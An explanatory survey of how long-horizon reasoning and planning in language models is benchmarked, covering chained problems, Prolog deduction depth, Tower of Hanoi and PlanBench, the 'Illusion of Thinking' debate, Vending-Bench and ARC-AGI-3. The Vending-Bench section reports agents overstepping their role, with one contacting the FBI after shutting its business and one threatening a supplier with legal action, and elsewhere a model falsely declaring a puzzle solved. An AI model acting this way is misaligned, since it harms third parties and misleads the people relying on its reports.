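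The training used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. It began with single problems and moved on to chains of two, three, four and five, with 200 training steps at each length. This curriculum raised accuracy on five-link chains from 3.6% to 9.8%. With the same amount of computation, training only on five-link chains gave 1.5%, and training on a random mixture of lengths gave zero. A model that almost never completes a long chain earns too few rewards to learn much. The curriculum works by making the model good enough at each length to earn some rewards at the next.

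The trained model also improved on tasks that don't come divided into steps:

| Task | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
| MATH-500 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| Propositional logic | 22.9% | 12.4% | 47.1% |
| Finding the largest island in a grid | 15.0% | 17.0% | 22.5% |
| LongBench-v2 (long documents) | 35.0% | 35.3% | 37.9% |

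The gain on AIME 2024 amounts to solving about three of 30 problems instead of one and a half. Accuracy fell from 3.7% to 2.6% on geometry, and from 76.2% to 74.9% on predicting the Game of Life, a grid simulation. The improvement in logic is the most striking, since ordinary training on the same problems made the model worse at it. Most of the difficulty with long chains remained after the curriculum, as five-link accuracy was still far below the 47% the product rule predicts from the model's new single-problem score.

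### Long chains of deduction

Word problems involve reading, arithmetic and some general knowledge. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) removes nearly all of this. Its test, ProloNg, uses Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a list of facts and rules. One rule might be that employees may access a system if they have approval and have completed security training. A second rule defines approval, a third defines something that approval requires, and so on down to plain facts, such as "Alice has completed her training." The model has to decide whether a given statement follows from the facts and rules.

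Depth is the number of rules on the longest path from the statement to a fact, and it ranges from 0 to 22 in steps of two. Each depth has 100 programs, each with one provable and one unprovable statement, which makes 2,400 questions in total. Always giving the same answer, or guessing at random, would therefore score about 50%.

Although 22 is a small depth compared with the thousands of additions in the running-total task, the programs are large because rules branch and a proof must include every branch. The median program at this depth has about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts and is 62,000 tokens long. An ordinary Prolog interpreter checks it in half a second.

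The researchers tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. All did nearly perfectly on shallow problems, and most approached 50% beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 until depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed highly accurate until depth 16 and still scored 67% at depth 20. *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction* (Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim), an earlier summary of the project, stated that all models eventually fail to beat chance, which is too strong for GPT-5.5's result at depth 20.

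As depth increased, most models answered "unprovable" more often. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements and correctly rejected 91 of the unprovable ones, for an overall accuracy of about 47%. The same bias would have produced a misleadingly high score if most of the statements had been unprovable.

Correct answers were often poorly justified too. The researchers create each unprovable statement by altering one necessary fact. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 such statements at depth 22, but the summary of its reasoning identified the altered fact in only 34 cases. In 21 others, the summary attributed the rejection to something the program actually supported. The Qwen3.5 models failed instead by running out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10, where the input is only about 2,500 tokens long.

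### Checking that length is the cause

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, argue that researchers should compare a model's result on a long task with a prediction from matched short stages before claiming a long-horizon failure. A shortfall suggests that something is making the long task harder than its parts would predict, but identifying the cause requires control conditions.

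One control presents the same problems in a single prompt without the links. If the model does just as badly, the drop comes from the amount of work rather than the dependence between problems. *R-HORIZON* includes this test for R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500. Accuracy on unlinked problems also fell below the product of the individual accuracies, so part of the shortfall comes from having many problems to solve at once. Accuracy on linked problems was significantly lower still. Errors spreading down the chain can't explain this extra loss, because one wrong answer fails the whole set in either version.

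The extra loss is puzzling because so few errors occurred in the links themselves. One published response suggests an explanation. The model solved the first problem correctly, but restated the second without the walking time it was supposed to calculate from the first answer, and concluded that the problem didn't contain enough information. An evaluator could easily classify this as an error in the second problem, although the link caused it.

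Supplying the correct earlier answer at each link tests whether the later problems are simply too hard. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 chains of real software bugs, 304 bugs in all. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing context, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the code contained correct fixes for all earlier bugs, but only 36.5% when it contained their own fixes. The first bug in each chain is the same in both conditions, so the loss on the remaining 204 is presumably closer to 33 percentage points. Keeping the transcript of the earlier work barely changed the result (36.9%), which suggests that the problem is the state of the code. Peng and colleagues note, however, that in one configuration, 318 of the 663 failures on later bugs involved bugs that the same systems could fix when they started from correct code. The systems would apparently have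 failed on the other 345 anyway.

This control works only if nothing else in the prompt changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave four DeepSeek models pairs of mathematics problems. The models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time when given nothing from the first, and 57.2% of the time when given the first problem's answer. But the second problem doesn't depend on the first, so the answer can't have supplied anything the models needed. The prompts also differed in their instructions, which may explain the gain.

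Evaluators can test whether input length explains a drop in accuracy by padding a short problem with irrelevant text until it is as long as the chain. If accuracy falls by the same amount, the extra reasoning steps are not responsible. Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a variant of this test because depth and input length rose almost together in their main test, and a first statistical analysis had attributed nearly the whole decline to length. They asked four open models questions of different depths about the same programs, so that shallow questions came with many rules they didn't need. The models looked up a single fact (depth 0) correctly 99% of the time in a 133-token program and 86% of the time in programs of about 2,600 tokens. At that longer length, accuracy fell further as depth increased, to 68% at depth 10. Both length and depth therefore reduce accuracy, at least in short programs.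 These results may not hold for inputs of 62,000 tokens, where length could matter much more.

A correction for guessing guards against mistaking chance for ability:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For ProloNg, where chance is 0.5, GPT-5.5's 67% at depth 20 becomes 34%. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses. With equal numbers of provable and unprovable statements, guesses that favour one answer don't distort the result, provided the model knows the answer equally often for both kinds. Guessing can also make a curve level off. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), which asks questions about routes through large networks, GPT-5.6-Luna and the Qwen3.5 models dropped to 39–48% at depth 8 and then seemed to level off at 34–42%. Such a plateau can mean that a model has stopped getting worse or that it is only guessing, so the graph also shows the accuracy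 of random guessing. For chains with numerical answers, chance is close to zero and shortcuts are the greater danger. *LongReasonArena* (2025) uses two strong models to find and remove problems that a model could solve by a shortcut or a guess.

### Bookkeeping or planning

In the mathematics chains, the prompt contains numbered problems and a description of what each one needs from the one before, so the model never has to decide what to do next. Such exercises arguably test bookkeeping more than planning, and Motwani and colleagues themselves call their chains "relatively artificial".

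ProloNg partly answers the objection, because it shuffles the rules and the model has to find the next one. But only one rule applies to each thing the model needs to prove, so it never has to choose between rules. Bug repair in *CodeWalk* involves more real decisions, since fixes in the same file can interfere with one another and the task doesn't set a fixed order.

The gains from training on chains are better evidence that chained problems involve a more general skill than following listed steps. The *h1* model improved on AIME problems, which don't list their steps. However, the gain could have come from more careful execution, which helps in any long solution, and most of the evidence is from one small model.

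*RECON* (2026) comes closer to separating the two abilities. Its questions require a model to reconstruct chains of 3 to 10 links from a long narrative. Systems given a complete map of what depended on what scored 100% on chains of 3 or 4 links and 50% on chains of 10. Systems that had to find the links themselves scored between 0% and 16% at every length. Following a long chain is therefore hard even when the whole structure is known, which justifies testing it. But finding the structure was much harder in this case, and a test that supplies the order of the steps doesn't measure that.

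"Bookkeeping" also may not be the right name for the failure. If models only lost track of intermediate results, writing down the state after every step should help. Chapra and colleagues had models do this on their puzzles about alliances and rivalries and found no benefit, though with only 20 trials they could have missed a moderate one.

The objection applies more to good scores than to bad ones. A model that fails a ten-link chain when given the order is unlikely to do better if it also has to work out the order, but a model that completes the chain may still be poor at planning. Peng and colleagues recommend testing each task in two versions, one that lists the stages and one that states only the goal. The difference between the scores would roughly measure how much planning adds to the difficulty. None of the chained tests described here includes both versions.

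## Using puzzles and planning problems of adjustable size

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of legal actions, and the solver has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Unlike chained exercises, planning problems require the model to decide what to do next. Computer scientists have long used such problems to compare classical planners, which are programs that search systematically for a valid plan.

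Puzzles are useful for testing language models because an evaluator can make them larger without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A ten-disk puzzle requires the same knowledge as a three-disk puzzle, so if a model solves the small one and fails the large one, the cause is probably not a lack of knowledge. A program can also generate new instances of many puzzles so that a model can't just recall the answers, although the famous puzzles were probably in its training data.

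### Checking a plan move by move

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical verifier for Tower of Hanoi. The program tracks which disks are on each peg. Before each move, it checks that both pegs exist, that the starting peg has a disk on it, that the named disk is on top, and that this disk won't land on a smaller one. After the last move, it compares the arrangement with the goal. One illegal move fails the whole attempt, but a solution may be longer than necessary.

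The verifier also records where the first error occurs, which may not be clear from the end of an answer. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt at the seven-disk puzzle by a small model, Qwen3-4B. The first 22 moves were legal, but move 23 put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is smaller. The model produced another 40 moves and then a statement that all the disks had arrived. A careless grader might have accepted that statement, even though any seven-disk solution takes at least 127 moves.

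### PlanBench and its disguised problems

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) adapts problems of the kind used in planning competitions into a test for language models. Its best-known part is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges coloured blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack it from another block, put it down, or stack it on another block. It holds one block at a time and can only take a block that has nothing on top. The main set contains 600 problems with three to five blocks, and their shortest solutions take 2 to 16 actions.

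The software translates the model's answer into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a validator executes it. In one published example, GPT-4 used six actions to solve a problem that required four, because it unnecessarily dismantled a second stack. The answer still received full credit. Overall, GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 problems (34.3%).

A model might solve Blocksworld by drawing on what it has read about stacking blocks instead of working from the rules in the prompt. PlanBench therefore includes versions with disguised names. Mystery Blocksworld changes "pickup" to "attack", "unstack" to "feast" and "handempty" to "harmony", according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). Another version uses random strings as names. The logic is unchanged, so a classical planner handles all the versions identically.

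GPT-4 solved only 26 of the 600 problems (4.3%) in Mystery Blocksworld. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4's score rose to only 10% when the prompt included a translation of the disguised names, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't be the whole difficulty. But the drop from the plain version doesn't prove that GPT-4 had solved that version from memory, because words like "feast" have their own meanings, which may mislead a model.

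The same study tested OpenAI's o1-preview within a week of its release. The model solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those in Mystery Blocksworld and 37.3% of those with random names. Because the plain set had become too easy to tell strong models apart, the researchers added 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. The model solved 23.6% of these. It also did badly on 100 problems that the researchers had made impossible to solve, recognising 27 as unsolvable and giving a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54.

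Reasoning models have improved a great deal since then. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from a planning competition. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and each classical planner had 30 minutes per problem.

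| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's result with random names doesn't seem to depend on remembering the domains. Its reasoning traces show that in four of the eight domains it often recognised the disguised domain from its structure, for example from rules that describe pushing boxes around a grid. It never did so in the other four. If recognition were raising the score, the random names should have lowered it more in the domains that Gemini didn't recognise, but Gemini solved seven fewer problems in each group (from 104 to 97 where it recognised the domain, and from 141 to 134 where it didn't).

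Names still affect how well other models plan. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the terms that describe the state of the blocks. The share of valid Blocksworld plans fell from 67.5% with the original terms to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model always attempted an answer, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible in the current state.

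### What "The Illusion of Thinking" found

Shojaee and colleagues, a team at Apple, published their study in June 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were recent reasoning models. They used four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi, with the number of disks as its size.
- Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue pieces on a line change sides. A piece may slide forward into the single gap or jump over one piece of the other colour.
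- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be in the company of someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.
- Blocks World, which resembles Blocksworld but gives the solver only three stacks, so there is no table on which to spread out all the blocks.

The models made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The researchers compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that didn't reason at length, and found three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. In the middle range, the reasoning models scored higher. On the largest puzzles, both kinds scored close to zero.

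The chain of thought grew longer with the size of the puzzle up to roughly the point where accuracy collapsed, and then it shrank, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Shojaee and colleagues also gave models a solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi and for Checkers Jumping. The models should then have only had to execute the steps, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. They concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding them, and suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

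### Whether a Tower of Hanoi solution fits in the answer

The first published reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared on 10 June 2025. It credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as having "intended" it "as obvious satire". Several of its objections are nevertheless serious, including one about output limits that requires some arithmetic.

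To move n disks, a player has to move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, then move the largest disk, then move the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 disks need 32,767. The prompt asked for each move as three numbers in brackets, such as [1, 0, 2]. Lawsen counts about 10 tokens per move, while Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) estimate 8 in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*.

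| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 8 per move | Tokens at 10 per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 248 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 262,136 | 327,670 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens can list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. The objection is therefore correct for 13 or more disks, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes when they revised the paper. A model that wrote the complete list in both its reasoning and its answer would run out of tokens even with 12 disks. The prompt told models to include complete lists in their reasoning, but Lawsen notes that they don't seem to do so on large puzzles.

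The limit can't explain the collapse. Khan and colleagues write that a limit at 13 disks matches the reported failures, but accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks, where the answer takes up at most about 4% of the allowance. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. As evidence, Lawsen quotes an output from someone else's replication that breaks off with a remark about not making the answer too long. Stopping early would produce a list of legal moves that ends too soon, but the simulator found errors, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for 8 disks and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for 10.

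Two later studies also suggest that the output limit is not the main cause of the failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) covers puzzles of up to 8 disks with 30,000 tokens available, and attributes the failures mainly to other causes. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as 4 disks. They mostly made legal moves but kept cycling through the same positions.

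Dellibarda Varela and colleagues see these failures as partly a limit of cognition. But splitting up the work doesn't reduce the number of moves that have to be right, and *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) shows that the drop in accuracy on a similar Hanoi task is consistent with a build-up of small random errors. Plotting accuracy by number of disks also makes the collapse look more sudden than it is, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its 8-disk puzzles, and with the same error rate per move it would solve about 3% with 9 disks.

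Shojaee and colleagues answer that chance isn't to blame, because DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed at 8 disks when they set it to choose the most likely token every time. This rules out unlucky sampling but not execution errors, since the most likely token can be wrong.

The fall in reasoning effort is harder to explain. Khan and colleagues compare it to a person giving up after seeing that a task is hopeless. Lawsen suggests that models avoid long answers, which would also cause the fall, at least on Tower of Hanoi. However, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini wrote fewer tokens per request once the puzzle became too hard, even though each request was for only a few moves.

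### Which objections apply to the other puzzles

| Puzzle | Size at which accuracy had collapsed | Moves needed at that size | Valid objection to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | About 8 disks | 255 | Answers for 13 or more disks don't fit |
| Checkers Jumping | 4 pieces per side | 24 | None about length or solvability |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 | No solution exists for 6 or more pairs |
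| Blocks World | About 30 blocks | Grows roughly in line with the blocks | The prompt asked for the shortest plan |

The most embarrassing objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for all the larger puzzles, but six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that size. A model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored zero. The revised paper understates the problem when it drops these sizes on the grounds that they need a four-person boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle.

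The main result holds without them, because the models already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings. One published trace shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet failing with only two pairs. The model rejected several legal moves as violations of the rule about agents, then missed a real violation and declared the solution correct. The prompt's five-move example of the answer format happens to be a valid solution to the same puzzle. At least in this attempt, the model had more trouble with the rule than with the length of the plan.

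Newer models did better on River Crossing within months. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues restricted the test to solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-person boat. The early collapse was therefore specific to particular models and is weak evidence of fundamental barriers.

Lawsen points out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, while the verifier accepted any valid sequence. Finding a valid plan can be easy even when finding the shortest one is very hard, so a model that followed the prompt may have done unnecessary work. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum". How much the wording affected the scores is unknown.

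Neither main objection applies to Checkers Jumping, because it always has a short solution. Shojaee and colleagues use it to show that their result with supplied algorithms isn't limited to Tower of Hanoi, whose algorithm models probably know already. But while the algorithm they supplied for Tower of Hanoi determines every move, the one for Checkers Jumping involves trying each possible move and backtracking from dead ends. A model that follows it faithfully still has to search, so failure on this puzzle is weak evidence that models can't carry out prescribed steps. Pushkin and Abbé supplied a proper strategy for the same puzzle and found that models got most steps right but kept failing on a few hard ones.

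### The ban on tools

A short computer program can easily solve all four puzzles, but Shojaee and colleagues didn't let models write one. Lawsen asked several models for a function that prints the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always produced a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models knew the algorithm, and it is consistent with the original finding that they couldn't carry it out by hand for hundreds of moves.

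Khan and colleagues used River Crossing to test the effect of the ban on tools. Without tools, o4-mini failed with five pairs and a boat for three, and sometimes answered that this solvable puzzle was logically impossible. With access to Python, both o4-mini and the non-reasoning model GPT-4o solved it by writing a program that tried all the possibilities. With 20 pairs and a boat for four, an exhaustive search was impractical. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty strategy and presented the invalid result. The first strategy that o4-mini tried was also faulty, but the model simulated the crossings, detected the failure and switched to a method that worked. These examples come from a handful of conversations, too few to measure how often tools help.

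Shojaee and colleagues compare their ban to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can work it out. This is a reasonable defence of a test of unaided reasoning, but it also means that the results provide little evidence of what the same models could do as agents, which normally have tools. For all four puzzles, the objection therefore applies to claims about solving problems in practice but not to claims about the chain of thought alone.

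### Long solutions and difficult searches

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed on three-pair River Crossing, which takes 11. Lawsen explains this result by arguing that the number of moves measures how much a solver has to write, not how hard it is to decide what to write.

A person who knows a simple rule can solve Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks, given enough patience, without looking ahead. The player alternates between moving the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

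River Crossing can also be solved by a simple rule if the boat holds four. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over. Each actor stays with their own agent, so the restriction on who may be together is never broken. With this method, 100 pairs need 197 crossings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles of this size. It did worst on a much smaller puzzle, with five pairs and a boat that holds three. There the pairs have to split up, most sequences of moves lead to a dead end, and the solver has to look ahead.

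The number of possible positions doesn't explain the difference between the puzzles. Three pairs and a boat can be arranged on two banks in at most 128 ways, while eight disks can be arranged on three pegs in 6,561. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar comparison and suspect that models had seen fewer River Crossing solutions in training. That explanation is compatible with Lawsen's, because a model can learn a rule in training that lets it solve a puzzle without searching, and a model without such a rule has to search even when the puzzle is small.

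The planning results of Corrêa and colleagues are consistent with this. Models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one such domain, Spanner, where the best classical planner solved 38. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a set of lifts. In Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can never come out, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems and the best planner solved 22. Even in Blocksworld, Gemini could often take the shortcut of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up, which makes the plan longer than necessary but requires almost no search.

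Puzzles that demand search remained difficult for strong models in early 2026. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) consists of pencil-and-paper logic puzzles whose steps a program can check. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27.3% of them in a single response with reasoning on, up from 6.0% for Opus 4.5. On a subset of 84 puzzles, Opus 4.6 improved from 28.6% to 33.3% when it could work in a loop and correct itself.

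Evaluators can sort planning problems by length without solving them first. Debnath and colleagues tested a standard heuristic that estimates plan length by ignoring the ways one action can undo another. Its ranking of problems had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by true shortest plan length in three domains. However, length alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is for a language model. When the same researchers replaced the terms in Blocksworld, every shortest plan kept its length, but the model solved about two-fifths fewer problems.

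## Testing agents in long simulated environments

Researchers use simulators to test agents on tasks that, unlike Tower of Hanoi, can't be fully planned before the first move. A simulator is a program that receives each action, updates an imaginary world and returns whatever the agent can observe. An agent running a simulated shop, for example, has to order stock before it knows what customers will buy, wait days to learn whether the order was sensible, and still be pursuing the same goal a thousand actions later. No single plan is correct, so evaluators usually score the final state of the simulated world.

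*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has agents run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for products and wholesalers, orders by email, and instructs a second agent, acting as an on-site worker, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each task is easy, but keeping them up for simulated months is difficult.

### What the designer has to decide

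The designer of a simulated environment first chooses what to hide from the agent. In Vending-Bench, every product has a normal price, a normal level of sales and a number for how strongly sales react to price. The simulator adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety on offer, and adds random noise. The agent sees only what sold the day before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred from these sales that weekends were busier, a pattern the human participant did not notice.

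The effects of an action can also be delayed. Goods arrive a few days after the agent orders them, so it has to remember what it ordered and not act as if it already had them.

Another design choice is to show the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. For anything older, it depends on its own notes, which it can keep in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries or a database that it can search by meaning. Giving every model the same limit makes the comparison fairer, but the score then partly reflects how well each model keeps and uses notes. Sonnet, for example, wrote a long summary every day but never reread any of them.

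The stopping rule can affect the ranking. Runs ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee ten days in a row. Each action moved the clock forward five minutes to five hours, so agents that did less per day reached later dates. One o3-mini run lasted 222 simulated days.

Finally, the score accumulates. Backlund and Petersson used net worth, which is cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. Net worth has no upper limit, so the test won't saturate as a pass-or-fail test can. But it counts stock the agent hasn't sold, and in its best run Sonnet kept buying new products when it could have restocked from storage. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one finished with more than $500 in cash, and it was not the run with the highest net worth.

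### How the first agents broke down

Each model had five runs, which typically used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours.

| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Fewest units sold in a run | Average day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 | 35 |
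| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 | 65 |

Sonnet made far more than the human on average, but its net worth did not grow in two of its five runs. The human baseline is one person who worked for five hours through a chat interface and was still selling on day 67, when the session ended. Some of Sonnet's lead comes from its longer runs. The participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they repeated the task, which is plausible, but a single run can't show how much people's results vary.

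Most breakdowns began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and that morning the agent told its worker to stock the machine, although the goods might not arrive until later in the day. The worker reported an error. Instead of checking again in the afternoon, as a person would, the agents tended to do something unrelated. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, found that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and reported a financial crime to the FBI. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing its tool calls as ordinary text and continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action at shorter and shorter notice, down to one second.

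Agents rarely recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after more than 700 useless messages, when it inferred from the date on an old email that its products had arrived. A context full of failures may make further failures more likely, as in self-conditioning, but the study had no control condition to confirm this.

The scoring penalized some of these collapses only lightly, because an agent that stops using tools also stops the clock and so stops paying the daily fee. Sonnet's worst result, $476, matches its balance after it gave up in its shortest run. That run apparently outscored the average run of four other models, including GPT-4o, which sold some products.

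### Whether a full context window was to blame

Backlund and Petersson conclude in their abstract that the breakdowns don't stem from memory limits. They compared the average day on which each model's 30,000-token context filled up with the average day it stopped selling, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. Sonnet stopped 51 days after its context was full, whereas Haiku stopped 24 days before and Gemini 2.0 Pro 86 days before. Three other Gemini models stopped within a week after theirs filled up.

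That correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and is 0.81 without that model. Even a high correlation would prove little, because a model that does less each day will both fill its context later and spread its sales over more days.

The input stops growing once the context is full, so growing input can't explain why Sonnet failed 51 days after that point. Forgetting could explain it, because old messages keep dropping out from then on. Changing the context limit is a more direct test. GPT-4o mini was run with limits of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more. This suggests that lack of room was not the main problem, although the evidence is five runs per setting with a weak model.

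### Vending-Bench 2 and its current results

Its successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, runs for one simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and counts only the money in the bank at the end. Conditions are also harsher. Suppliers may quote absurd prices, switch the goods or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A slide Petersson presented in May (AI Engineer, 2026) gives the length as 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other agent tests listed.

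| Model | Developer | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 come from a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (mid-November 2026). Those for Grok, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

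The best models now stay coherent for the whole simulated year. According to Andon Labs, they use their tools at a steady rate throughout and stand out by getting good prices, either by negotiating or by finding better suppliers. Differences among the top models therefore probably reflect bargaining more than coherence, which the original test was designed to measure. There is still plenty of room for improvement. Epoch AI's summary of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly four times the best result, though nobody has reported a person actually earning that much.

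### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of 135 handmade turn-based games without instructions. A vending agent is told what its tools do and what its goal is, but here the player has to find out what each action does, what the rules are and what counts as winning, and then use this knowledge on later levels. Each game has been solved by at least two people without special training.

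The score depends on action efficiency, meaning how few actions a player needs to complete a level. As a baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. If that median is 40, an agent that completes the level in 80 actions is half as efficient. Only moves in the game count as actions, however much the agent thinks between them.

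When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every frontier model scored below 1%, R&D World reports. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays to find out why. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. The analysts wrote down a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most commonly, models failed because they noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Opus had seen by its sixth step that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. Models also mistook new games for old ones. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout. Models could also win a level by accident. Opus cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming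 that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking and scored 2.04% on the game.

Opus tended to fail by settling on a wrong theory and acting on it with confidence, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea and then moved on to others. The evidence for the two models is not fully comparable, because GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning traces in the normal test. Its explanations come from separate runs in which the setup encouraged it to describe its thinking.

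The top models overcame these failures within months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July 2026, then GPT-6 at 99.95% on 2 September. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. The test is saturated for these models, but it still separates them from weaker ones such as Grok 4.7, at 10.05%, and Claude Haiku 5.5, at 2.82%.

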